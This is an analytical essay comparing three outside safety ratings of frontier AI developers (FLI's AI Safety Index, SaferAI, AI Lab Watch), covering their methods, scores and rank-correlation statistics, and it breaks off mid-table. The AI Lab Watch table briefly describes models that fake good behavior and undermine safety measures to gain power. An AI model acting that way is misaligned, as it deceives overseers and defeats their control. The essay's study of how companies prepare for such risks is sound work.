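# Do AI Safety Rankings Agree Because the Companies Differ? The Order of Frontier Developers in the FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch Ratings, 2024 to 2026

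## How the three ratings are made

Three outside ratings of AI companies' safety work have put the same companies in a similar order since 2024. They are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the ratings by the research nonprofit SaferAI and the website AI Lab Watch. Anthropic usually comes first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers behind them. The raters may agree because the companies differ in how well they handle the risks of their models. They could also agree because they read the same company papers, whether or not those papers describe what the companies do.

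To tell these apart, we need to know what each rater looked at, who did the judging, and how the judgments became a number. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A rating is a published score or grade for a company's safety work, and the rater is the body that issues it. Raters score each company on a set of criteria. Each criterion is one question, such as whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws in its models.

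### What the companies publish

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

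In a good framework, the company's central commitment is to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a level of ability that the company has identified as dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, call this an "if-then" relationship, and add that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

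A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. The framework, by contrast, contains the company's promises about future models.

Both documents are disclosure, meaning what a company makes public about its safety work. Practice is what the company actually does, which can fall short of what it discloses or go beyond it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company can also do careful work that it never writes up. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which is happening, and the raters admit this. The Future of Life Institute says that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and that it has trouble distinguishing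 poor transparency from poor safety work.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes its index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition is the fourth, and FLI's home page showed no later one in early December 2026.

The edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. FLI chose them partly from the April 11, 2026 leaderboard of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

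FLI uses 37 criteria, which it calls indicators, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 criteria): how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current Harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, protection of users' data, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the content of the published framework, on criteria that FLI takes from SaferAI.
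- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes or reports to governments, which voluntary pledges it has joined, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

FLI staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with company leaders. They also used benchmark results, press investigations and a 35-question survey, which they emailed to the companies on April 20. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, and answering it is one of the Information Sharing criteria.

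The Current Harms domain relies most on evidence from outside the companies. Two of its benchmarks come from Stanford University, and others from the Center for AI Safety and the TrustLLM project. Its criteria on incidents and military use are new in this edition. In other domains, the criteria depend on what companies are willing to disclose. FLI would like to know how much each company spends on protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies rarely disclose this, so the index has no criterion for it, and FLI instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their own models. This is a sensible way to get a usable score, but it leaves some important practices ungraded.

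The staff then sorted the evidence by criterion into grading sheets, with notes on the relevant Chinese, European and American state rules. These notes were background and set no grading thresholds. On June 3 the sheets went to seven reviewers: the AI researchers David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. FLI says it picked them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. They drew on their own knowledge but did not investigate the nine companies independently. They all worked from the same sheets, so a mistake or gap in them could affect every grade.

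Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company one letter grade for the whole domain, rather than scoring the 37 criteria one by one. Reviewers grade against absolute standards and do not rank the companies. The criteria within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer who thinks whistleblower protection is the most important part of governance can let it dominate the grade, while another may care more about who controls the board. Not every reviewer grades every domain.

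FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C in one domain, its score there would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or about 2.4, and would count for one sixth of its overall score.

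The domains count equally but contain different numbers of criteria, so some criteria are likely to matter more than others. If a reviewer gave equal weight to every criterion in a domain, each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up about 1.7% of the overall grade and each of the four in Existential Safety about 4.2%. The actual weights are unknown because they depend on how the seven reviewers privately weighed the criteria.

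FLI also keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot calculate how far the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0 might mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. FLI publishes many of the reviewers' comments, which give some idea of their reasons. A generally harsh reviewer matters less for the ranking, because marking all nine companies down by the same amount lowers their scores without changing their order.

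### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI bases its ratings on risk management, the discipline that airlines and nuclear plants use to keep accidents rare. It published its first ratings in October 2024. SaferAI's *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes a scale from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong) for each of three dimensions: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is tolerable, and reducing it. SaferAI did not yet rate internal governance separately, partly because good governance improves everything else and it worried about counting governance twice.

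For that first edition, SaferAI's researchers considered all public documents, including system cards and research papers. They now consider only safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A framework commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may record something it did once. Companies also differ a great deal in how much they publish, which could favor the larger ones. And system cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, so they are hard to score consistently.

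One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has an internal process that looks for unknown risks before release. Anthropic gets 0% on it because its framework doesn't commit to such a process, even though its researchers described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers in mind, in 2022. SaferAI's view that companies should put such a process in writing is defensible, but it means the score measures written commitment, and readers who want to know about practice have to infer it.

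The current method has 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria are adapted from an earlier scheme by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and colleagues. Criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum amount of risk it is willing to accept, at least in words and for every kind of risk it covers. A company could do this by naming an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons, but describing a scenario is enough.

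SaferAI's researchers place each framework on a seven-step scale:

- 0%: no mention of the matter.
- 10%: a bare acknowledgment.
- 25%: a partial treatment with sparse detail.
- 50%: a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: substantial detail and only minor gaps.
- 90%: a comprehensive treatment.
- 100%: the highest possible standard.

On criterion 2.1.1.1, Meta scores 75%, OpenAI and xAI 50%, Anthropic 25% and Google DeepMind 10%. A neighboring criterion requires the same tolerance to be stated with probabilities, and no company scores above 10% on it. Another requires it to be stated entirely in numbers, and every company scores zero.

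This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the overall score. It counts for a third of its group, which counts for 80% of the section on setting a risk tolerance. That section counts for 35% of its dimension, and the dimension for 25% of the overall score. The 65-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind on this criterion therefore contributes about 1.5 points to the difference between their final ratings. The same calculation isn't possible for the FLI index, because its reviewers don't state their weights.

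Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a 75% here does not mean that Meta tolerates less risk than Google DeepMind. A company that set out a reckless tolerance in precise terms could score higher than a cautious one that was vague about it. Firmer wording also scores higher, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". This scoring follows from SaferAI's view that frameworks are meant to let outsiders check later whether a company kept its word.

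SaferAI's staff do the scoring. One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. A reader who thinks Google DeepMind deserved more than 10% can look up the reasoning and dispute it. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage merits 25% or 50%.

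They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates and one of the twelve companies they score. This is a clear conflict of interest, but the published reasoning lets others check the result. The other eleven companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The study covers the companies that kept a promise, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to publish a framework. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) made the same promise but had not published a framework, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. The study therefore leaves out companies with no framework rather than ranking them last.

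The study scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, not the February 2026 version, which FLI's reviewers criticized for weakening a commitment to pause. SaferAI also keeps its ratings online and last updated them in July 2026, according to FLI.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as an "unincorporated, unfunded" project with no affiliations. He later replaced the first scorecard with one written from scratch, which he announced on May 26, 2025, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). The new scorecard covers seven companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

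He is concerned that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the scorecard covers little else. It has no category for users' privacy, watermarking or everyday harms. He lists actions companies could take to reduce extreme risks, collects public information on what they are doing, and scores each company from 0 to 100% in seven categories.

| Category | Weight | What the company should do |
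|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test models for dangerous abilities and prepare to check how they would act when the stakes are high |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behavior and undermine safety measures to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers with access and mentoring |
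| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop people from using its models to cause a catastrophe |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and abilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous abilities that arrive soon and for safety turning out to be hard |

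The weights reflect both how important a category currently is for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about it. Planning, for example, may get 6% because it matters less than testing, or because a company's plans are hard to see from outside. Stein-Perlman gives security its own category, while FLI decided that there was too little public information to do so. A company that says nothing about its defenses can therefore lose points on AI Lab Watch, even though security does not directly enter the FLI index.

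Stein-Perlman writes on the front page of AI Lab Watch, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and describes the weights and many of the scores as largely judgment calls. When he announced the new version, he said he didn't "feel great about the numbers". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked in the comments why, in that case, there were so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. The front page has no scale like SaferAI's defining what earns a given score. I would therefore trust a large gap between two companies more than a gap of a few points.

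According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on September 15, 2025, so it covers no models or policies from 2026.

### Where the three overlap

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in all three ratings, so any agreement among all three covers only those five companies. Fewer ratings support the low position of the Chinese developers. The SaferAI study does not score any Chinese company and AI Lab Watch scores only DeepSeek, so the position of the others is based on the FLI index alone.

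| Rating | Evidence | Who judges | How the scores combine | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Company documents, survey answers, benchmark results and press reports, up to June 3, 2026 | Seven outside reviewers, not all of them in every domain | Average of reviewers' grades in each of six domains, then average of the domains | Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
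| SaferAI, study by Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks only | Two SaferAI researchers score, two more review | Weighted average of 65 criteria, with four dimensions at 25% each | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information on company actions, last updated September 15, 2025 | Zach Stein-Perlman | Weighted average of seven categories | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

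## Lining up the scores and measuring the agreement

The three raters use different scales, publish at different times and cover different companies, so anyone comparing them has to line up the scores first. Even then, high measured agreement can come from one or two companies that every rater finds easy to rank.

### The overall scores

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its index. The first, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. FLI added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026.

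The table below combines three press reports to give SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported scores of 2.2 out of 5 for Anthropic and 0 for xAI, but only labels for the rest, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". When SaferAI published new scores in July 2025, TIME put Meta's earlier score at 14%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's earlier score was twice Meta's, which implies about 28%. None of the reports gives OpenAI's 2024 score, but TIME wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had overtaken Google for second place, which would make it third in 2024.

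| Company | FLI Dec 2024 | FLI Jul 2025 | FLI Dec 2025 | FLI Jul 2026 | SaferAI Oct 2024 | SaferAI Jul 2025 | SaferAI study | AI Lab Watch Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 44% | 35% | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | "weak" | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | about 28% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 14% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
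| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | – | – | – | 1% |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | "very weak" | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | – | 18% | 3% |

FLI's scores run from 0 to 4.3. The others are percentages, with Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 converted to 44%. A dash means there is no overall score.

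The "SaferAI study" column has the scores from Stelling and colleagues, which may be out of date for any company that has since rewritten its framework. The study also covers six companies missing from the table: G42 (24%), Amazon (18%), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). G42 comes third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and neither of the other raters covers it.

SaferAI's scores from October 2024 and July 2025 can't be compared directly. Between the two dates, SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks, and its researchers told TIME that a more detailed method explained some of the changes in scores. Among the five companies that all three raters cover, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 44 points to 17.

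AI Lab Watch has a similar break between the scorecard that *Introducing AI Lab Watch* announced on April 30, 2024, and the one Stein-Perlman later replaced it with. A company could have moved between the two simply because he changed the questions, so the table includes only the newer one. The July 2025 scores are close to his final ones. He later raised Meta from 1% to 6% on risk assessment, for example, and OpenAI from 5% to 9% on misuse prevention. Applying his weights to the final scores in the five largest categories gives Anthropic about 25 points, Google DeepMind 18, OpenAI 16, Meta 6 and xAI 2, the same order as in July.

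The table has only FLI's scores for the Chinese developers, except for DeepSeek, which came last on AI Lab Watch with 1%, two points below xAI and Microsoft. On FLI's scores, the Chinese developers have trailed the leading three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) in every edition, but not always the other Western companies. Zhipu AI came fourth of six in December 2024, ahead of xAI and Meta and only 0.21 behind OpenAI. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished above xAI and Mistral, and FLI gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

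In its July 2025 edition, FLI also warned against reading too much into Chinese companies' low scores. It pointed out that it scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI when the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### Making the scores comparable

July 2025 is the best month for comparing all three raters. FLI and SaferAI both published on July 17, and the AI Lab Watch scores are from July 13. FLI had gathered its evidence between March 24 and June 24 and finished scoring before xAI released Grok 4. Matching the dates matters because companies rewrite their policies, sometimes just before a release. If one rater assessed a company before such a change and another assessed it afterward, their scores could differ even if their judgment didn't.

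The comparison can also cover only the five companies that all three raters score. This leaves out some information, such as G42's third place in SaferAI's study.

The scores can't be compared directly across raters. In July 2025 Anthropic earned 61% of the maximum from FLI, 35% from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI scored Anthropic against what it would expect of a nuclear plant or an airline, so its lower score doesn't mean that its researchers thought less of Anthropic than FLI's reviewers did. Ranks avoid this problem because every rater has a first place and a fifth place, whatever the scale.

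Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between companies. SaferAI put OpenAI 11 points above Meta and Meta 2 points above Google DeepMind, but both gaps become a difference of one place. Ranks also don't show a drop in score that leaves a company's position unchanged. Anthropic lost 9 points with SaferAI between October 2024 and July 2025 but stayed first. TIME reported that the score fell partly because Anthropic had changed its policy days before it released its Claude 4 models, dropping a commitment to deal with insider threats by the time it released models that capable. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process".

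The ratings could agree on the order of the companies even if all of them were unprepared, so ranking first does not mean that a company's safety work is good. Anthropic's best result from FLI is a C+, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak" in July 2025. FLI wrote in its December 2025 report that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

### The agreement in July 2025

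These are the ranks of the five companies, with the columns needed for the calculations:

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Sum of ranks | Sum minus 9 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −6 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 25 |

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how alike two orderings are. The usual one is Spearman's rho. When there are no ties, the formula is:

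rho = 1 − (6 × Σd²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Two identical orders give 1, an order and its reverse give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Because the differences are squared, one company that moves two places lowers the result more than two companies that move one place each.

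Anthropic and OpenAI each have the same rank in the FLI and SaferAI ratings. Google DeepMind's and xAI's ranks each differ by one place, and Meta's differs by two. The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so rho is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Between FLI and AI Lab Watch, every company's rank except Anthropic's differs by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and rho is 0.80. Between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, the ranks of OpenAI and Meta differ by one place and Google DeepMind's by two, so the squared differences sum to 6 and rho is 0.70.

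The ordinary (Pearson) correlations, calculated from the scores rather than the ranks, are 0.86, 0.92 and 0.68 for the same three pairs, so the agreement does not depend on using ranks.

With only five companies, agreement between any single pair of raters is not strong evidence, even though these values look high. Five companies can be put in only 120 different orders, and rho can change only in steps of 0.1. A rater who ordered the companies at random would match another rater's order with a rho of at least 0.70 in 14 of the 120 orders (12%), and with a rho of at least 0.80 in 8 of them (7%).

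Kendall's W takes all three raters together. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far three or more orderings agree. The idea is to add up each company's ranks. If the raters agree, the top company collects a very low total and the bottom company a very high one. If they disagree, the totals bunch around the middle, which is 9 for three raters and five companies. The formula is:

W = (12 × S) / (m² × (n³ − n))

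S is the sum of the squared distances from the middle (the last column of the table), and m is the number of raters. Here S is 36 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 25 = 74, so W is (12 × 74) / (9 × 120) = 888/1080, or 0.82.

W slightly overstates agreement when there are few raters. If three raters order the companies at random, it averages 0.33 rather than 0. W also gives the same information as the average of the three rhos, so with three raters a W of 0.82 always corresponds to an average rho of 0.73.

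This much agreement is unlikely to arise by chance. With one rater's order fixed, the other two can produce 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations, of which 217 (1.5%) give a W of 0.82 or more. Three independent random orderings would have the same leader one time in 25, since the second and third raters would each have a one in five chance of matching the first rater's top company.

The calculation rules out only that the orders are random and unconnected, which nobody seriously believed. W would also be high if three people read the same company documents and were misled by them in the same way.

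The five companies form ten pairs, and all three raters put the same company ahead in seven of them. If the orders were random, one would expect agreement on two or three pairs. Anthropic is ahead in four of the seven. In the other three, OpenAI is ahead of Meta, OpenAI is ahead of xAI, and Google DeepMind is ahead of xAI. The raters disagree on the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI.

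All seven of those results hold in every column of the table of overall scores, from October 2024 to July 2026. Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI ranks above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind ranks above xAI. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is less consistent, because SaferAI placed Meta higher in July 2025 and again in the later study. The raters therefore disagree even about the top three. FLI and AI Lab Watch both have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while SaferAI had Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025.

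### How much depends on single companies

Anthropic alone accounts for 36 of the 74 points in S, and xAI for another 25. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together add 13.

The agreement depends partly on Anthropic's first place. Among the other four companies, rho falls to 0.40 for FLI and SaferAI, 0.60 for FLI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.40 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. W falls to 0.64, and random orders of four companies would produce a value at least that high about 15% of the time. The agreement among all five companies is hard to attribute to chance, but the agreement among these four could plausibly be due to chance, though four companies are too few to settle the question.

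Several places in the rankings also depend on very small differences in score. SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind two points apart, and its researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about individual marks. If the two companies had swapped places, SaferAI's rho would have been 0.90 with each of the other raters, and W would have been 0.91.

Meta and xAI were just as close on AI Lab Watch, at 5% and 3%. Meta got 28% for boosting safety research and 0% for sharing risk information, and xAI got the reverse. They were level or nearly level on everything else. Meta finished ahead because Stein-Perlman gives research a weight of 14% and information sharing 8%. If he had swapped those two weights, xAI would have finished ahead. AI Lab Watch's rho with FLI would then have risen to 0.90, and its rho with SaferAI would have dropped to 0.50.

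W would have changed much less, to 0.80. With five companies, a reasonable change to one mark or weight can easily shift a single rho by 0.2, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 in July 2025 does not show that FLI is closer to AI Lab Watch than to SaferAI.

Ignoring the dates has an effect of similar size. The only change in FLI's order by its latest edition, in July 2026, was that Meta had moved ahead of xAI. Comparing that edition with the other two raters' July 2025 scores would give a rho of 0.90 with each and a W of 0.89. The agreement would look stronger, but FLI's ratings would be a year newer than the others.

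The late 2024 ratings allow one more comparison, between SaferAI in October and FLI in December. Both put Anthropic first. SaferAI labeled Google DeepMind and OpenAI both "weak", so their order depends on TIME's account alone, which implies that Google DeepMind was second. Rho is 0.90 with that order and 0.80 if the two are reversed. If that order is right, both raters had OpenAI behind Google DeepMind in 2024 and ahead of it by July 2025. A real change at the companies or new documents that both raters read could explain the shift.

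### FLI's order from one edition to the next

FLI is the only rater with four editions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in all of them. Anthropic has always been first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapped places after the first edition and have kept that order since.

In December 2024, third-placed OpenAI scored only 0.21 above fourth-placed Zhipu AI. The gap between third and fourth place grew to 0.53 in July 2025 and 0.91 in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute wrote of a "clear divide" between the top performers and the rest. In July 2026 it was 0.69. With a gap of that size, reviewers can disagree a good deal without changing which companies are in the top three.

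Below the gap there is much less order to be found. Rho between FLI's December 2025 and July 2026 editions is 0.79 for the eight companies in both. For the five below the leading three, it is 0.10:

| Company | Score, Dec 2025 | Rank among the five | Score, Jul 2026 | Rank among the five | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 1 | 0.65 | 4 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 3 | 1.32 | 1 | 4 |
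| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 5 | 0.87 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so rho is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Of the 120 possible orders, 57, or nearly half, would agree at least this well. The five companies' order in December was almost no help in predicting their order in July.

The rank correlation of 0.79 for all eight companies is high only because the top three kept their places. With those three fixed and the other five shuffled at random, rho still averages 0.76, and it would be 0.52 even if the five finished in exactly the reverse order. A whole list can therefore have a high rank correlation even when the order of its lower half is close to random.

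The same check applies to each pair of successive editions. The last column shows the average over every possible order of the other companies, with the top three kept in their actual places.

| Editions | Companies in both | Rho, all | Rho, below the leading three | Average rho if the others were shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 and Jul 2025 | 6 | 0.77 | −0.50 (three companies) | 0.83 |
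| Jul 2025 and Dec 2025 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 (four companies) | 0.82 |
| Dec 2025 and Jul 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.10 (five companies) | 0.76 |

Below the top three companies, only the middle pair shows much stability, but a random order of four companies would score 0.80 or higher one time in six. The first pair agreed less than random orders would on average, mostly because Zhipu AI fell from fourth place to sixth.

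The five lower-scoring companies were nearly tied in December 2025, which explains part of the movement that followed. Their scores lay within 0.19 of a grade point, and Meta was 0.02 behind Z.ai. If all eight reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising a company's grade by a full letter in one domain would have added 0.02 to its overall score, about enough to bring Meta level with Z.ai. Where fewer reviewers graded a domain, each could move the score by more.

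The domain grades were just as close. All five companies had an F in Existential Safety, and all five had a D or a D+ in Risk Assessment and in Governance and Accountability. FLI listed them from fourth to eighth, but a five-way tie for fourth would have been fairer.

There was also real movement. By July 2026 the same five companies were spread over 0.85 of a grade point. Meta had gained 0.22 after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI, which had stopped answering the survey, had lost 0.52 and DeepSeek had lost 0.55. Those changes are too large to come from one reviewer changing their mind about one domain. None of the leading three moved by more than 0.07. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3.

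### Why FLI's editions are not independent repeats

Anthropic comes first in all eight columns of the table of overall scores. Eight independent random orderings of five companies would agree on the leader one time in 78,125, but that figure doesn't apply here because four of the columns are FLI editions and three are SaferAI editions. Editions from the same rater aren't independent, so each new one shouldn't count as fresh confirmation of the order.

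FLI deliberately changes little between editions so that readers can follow each company over time. In July 2026, 35 of the 37 criteria came from the December edition. Six of the seven reviewers had also served in December; Robert Trager was new, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have been on the panel for each of the last three editions.

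If these reviewers have a blind spot or favor a particular company, that will probably affect their scores in every edition. Similarly, if a criterion rewards the wrong thing, using it for four editions makes the scores steadier but no more accurate. A new edition from the same reviewers still provides some information about the companies, but scores from different reviewers would be a better check.

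For the top three companies, then, the December 2025 and July 2026 results together provide only a little more evidence than a single result. The second result adds some because FLI's staff gathered new information, the reviewers could have changed their minds, and a large failure at one of the three companies could have shown up in the scores.

The changes in order among the other companies are more informative, because nearly the same criteria and panel would be expected to produce the same order even if that order were wrong. The two new criteria can't be the whole explanation, since both were in Current Harms and some of the biggest drops were in other domains. Risk Assessment kept its six criteria, yet Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F there, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F.

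Either the reviewers had become stricter about thin evidence or the evidence had become worse. FLI could help readers tell which by publishing each reviewer's grades without names. If the reviewers who served on both panels lowered their marks, the change in the panel's membership would not explain the drop, and their written reasons might show why they did so. For now, a company's exact rank below the top three is a poor predictor of its rank in the next edition.

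## Finding where the order changes, and why

In July 2025 the three raters disagreed about which company should rank higher in three pairs: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI. The cause of each disagreement affects how to interpret it. Both orders could be right if, for example, one rater counted research papers and another didn't. But if two raters scored the same safeguards differently, a reader has to work out whose scores to trust.

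### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Several agencies sell them, and the agencies often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and traced their disagreements to three causes:

- Scope: one rater covers a subject that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
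- Measurement: both raters cover a subject but score it differently. One might check whether a company has a code of conduct, while another counts how often something goes wrong.
- Weight: both raters cover a subject, but it counts for more in one rating than in the other.

To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories. They could then see which categories each agency left out, and how far two agencies' scores differed in the categories they shared. They attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight, so the agencies would have disagreed almost as much if they had all used the same weights.

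Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in specific categories. A company that benefits from a halo effect would score well in every category, so it would stay on top however someone changed the weights.

These percentages don't carry over to AI companies, because five shared companies are too few for such a calculation and FLI's reviewers don't reveal their weights. AI raters also seem to agree more than the ESG agencies do. An earlier MIT Sloan version of the study gave an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies, while the three AI ratings averaged 0.82 in July 2025. But the method also works on one pair of companies at a time, and Meta and Google DeepMind are a good pair to start with.

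### Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch and FLI both rated Google DeepMind higher, with AI Lab Watch giving it 20% and Meta 5%. The table shows the two companies' scores in SaferAI's four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. It also includes G42 because it came third overall.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
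|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

AI Lab Watch had these category scores on July 13, 2025, when Google DeepMind's total was 21%:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
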